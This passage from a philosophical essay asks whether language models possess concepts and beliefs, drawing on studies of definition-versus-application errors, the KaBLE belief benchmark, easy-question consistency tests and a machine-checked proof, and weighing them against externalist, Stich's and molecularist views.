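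A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions for exams, so a correct definition doesn't establish understanding in people either. It also objects that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the same tasks to any people. This is a serious gap, because their argument depends on the claim that no human would make this combination of mistakes. They do give examples of errors that seem very unlikely in a person, and they found that requiring several correct classifications as well as a definition improved the prediction only modestly.

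The reply is also right that the published figure for classification, 0.55, overstates how often models were wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1, and the actual error rate was about 28 per cent. But the reply also halves the figures for producing and editing examples, which had not been doubled.

Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to say whether the example fit the concept. They doubled the rate of inconsistent answers, so that chance would score 1. GPT-4o scored 0.64, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, scored 0.03. Inconsistency of this kind therefore varied widely even among models of that time.

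More recent models do better, though not uniformly. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list the acceptable answers in advance. With their reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged correctly 93 to 96 per cent of the time on one kind of problem. GPT-5.1 was 26 percentage points worse at listing the answers and Opus only 8 points worse, but both had a large gap on problems involving computer code. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models on definitions that had been altered to make them wrong, and found 69 that every model accepted. In its written reasoning, a model sometimes pointed out the flaw and then accepted the definition anyway.

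For a social externalist, such errors need not rule out belief. Burge's patient misapplies "arthritis" to his thigh and still has beliefs about arthritis, and a model that defines a sonnet correctly but writes a bad one seems to have at least as good a claim to beliefs about sonnets. The errors matter more on Stich's theory, where belief attribution depends on how similar the model's state is to ours. If Mancoridis and colleagues are right that no human makes this pattern of mistakes, the model's state is less similar to ours than its correct definition suggests. For a molecularist, it matters which applications failed. A model that could define "assassination" but couldn't say whether the victim was dead would lack the essential link between assassination and death, but one that merely wrote an unconvincing story about an assassination wouldn't.

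The KaBLE benchmark, which Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Belief in the Machine*, tests how models apply the concept of belief. A typical question states "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The answer is always yes, even when X is false. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the published study covered 24 models, and the newer ones were on average 34 per cent less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found that the result depends heavily on the verb. Across ten models, accuracy was 50 points lower for false claims than for true ones after "I vaguely remember", but 14 points higher after "I seriously doubt". The models often checked whether X was true instead of answering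 the question. Telling them not to do this raised their accuracy on false claims from 48 to 81 per cent for verbs such as "believe" and "think", so much of the failure seems to come from answering the wrong question. KaBLE also tests only whether models grasp the concept of belief, not whether they have beliefs. Children under four typically fail the test with the puppets and the chocolate, but this isn't taken to show that they have no beliefs.

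### Easy questions and a machine-checked proof

Language models also fail easy questions, but often only some of the time, whereas Mrs. T fails the same ones every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all four variants, their average fell to 86 per cent.

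Some of this fall is arithmetic, because a model that gives each answer correctly with a probability of 97 per cent, independently of the others, will get four in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time. The questions are also harder for models than typical easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built them from ones that at least one of five models had got wrong. Also, 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from questions about what is in a picture, which have little to do with whether a model understands the word "assassinated".

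The pattern is still informative because it resembles the one Warrington and Shallice used to separate lost knowledge from knowledge that a patient can't always reach. With several tries, the five best models could solve every family of questions, so their mistakes look more like those of the stroke patients than those of people with semantic dementia. If someone asked such a model a hundred times whether an assassinated man was dead and it got one answer wrong, few people would conclude that it lacked the concept of death, though they might reasonably hesitate to rely on it.

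The same models can carry out extremely long chains of inference. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations that describe how fluids flow can ever break down. In formal verification, a computer program checks the proof and accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the definitions and earlier steps. The result therefore can't be due to a fluent style or a generous reader.

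If having a concept means mastering the inferences it takes part in, as Brandom holds, this is about the best evidence there could be, at least for mathematical concepts. But a model can make any number of failed attempts, since only the successful proof has to pass the checker. The result therefore shows what models can do at their best, while Kelly and colleagues measured how often they fall short of that.

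The proof is also evidence of the kind of reasoning that Mrs. T never lost. A checker would approve her inference about Ohio even if "assassinated" were replaced with "gorped", as long as the premises contained everything the conclusion needed. She failed when she had to supply the missing premise that assassinated people die. The implanted facts about cakes and gravity come much closer to testing whether a model can supply missing premises, because nobody tells it which of its other facts it will need to work out a bakery's budget.
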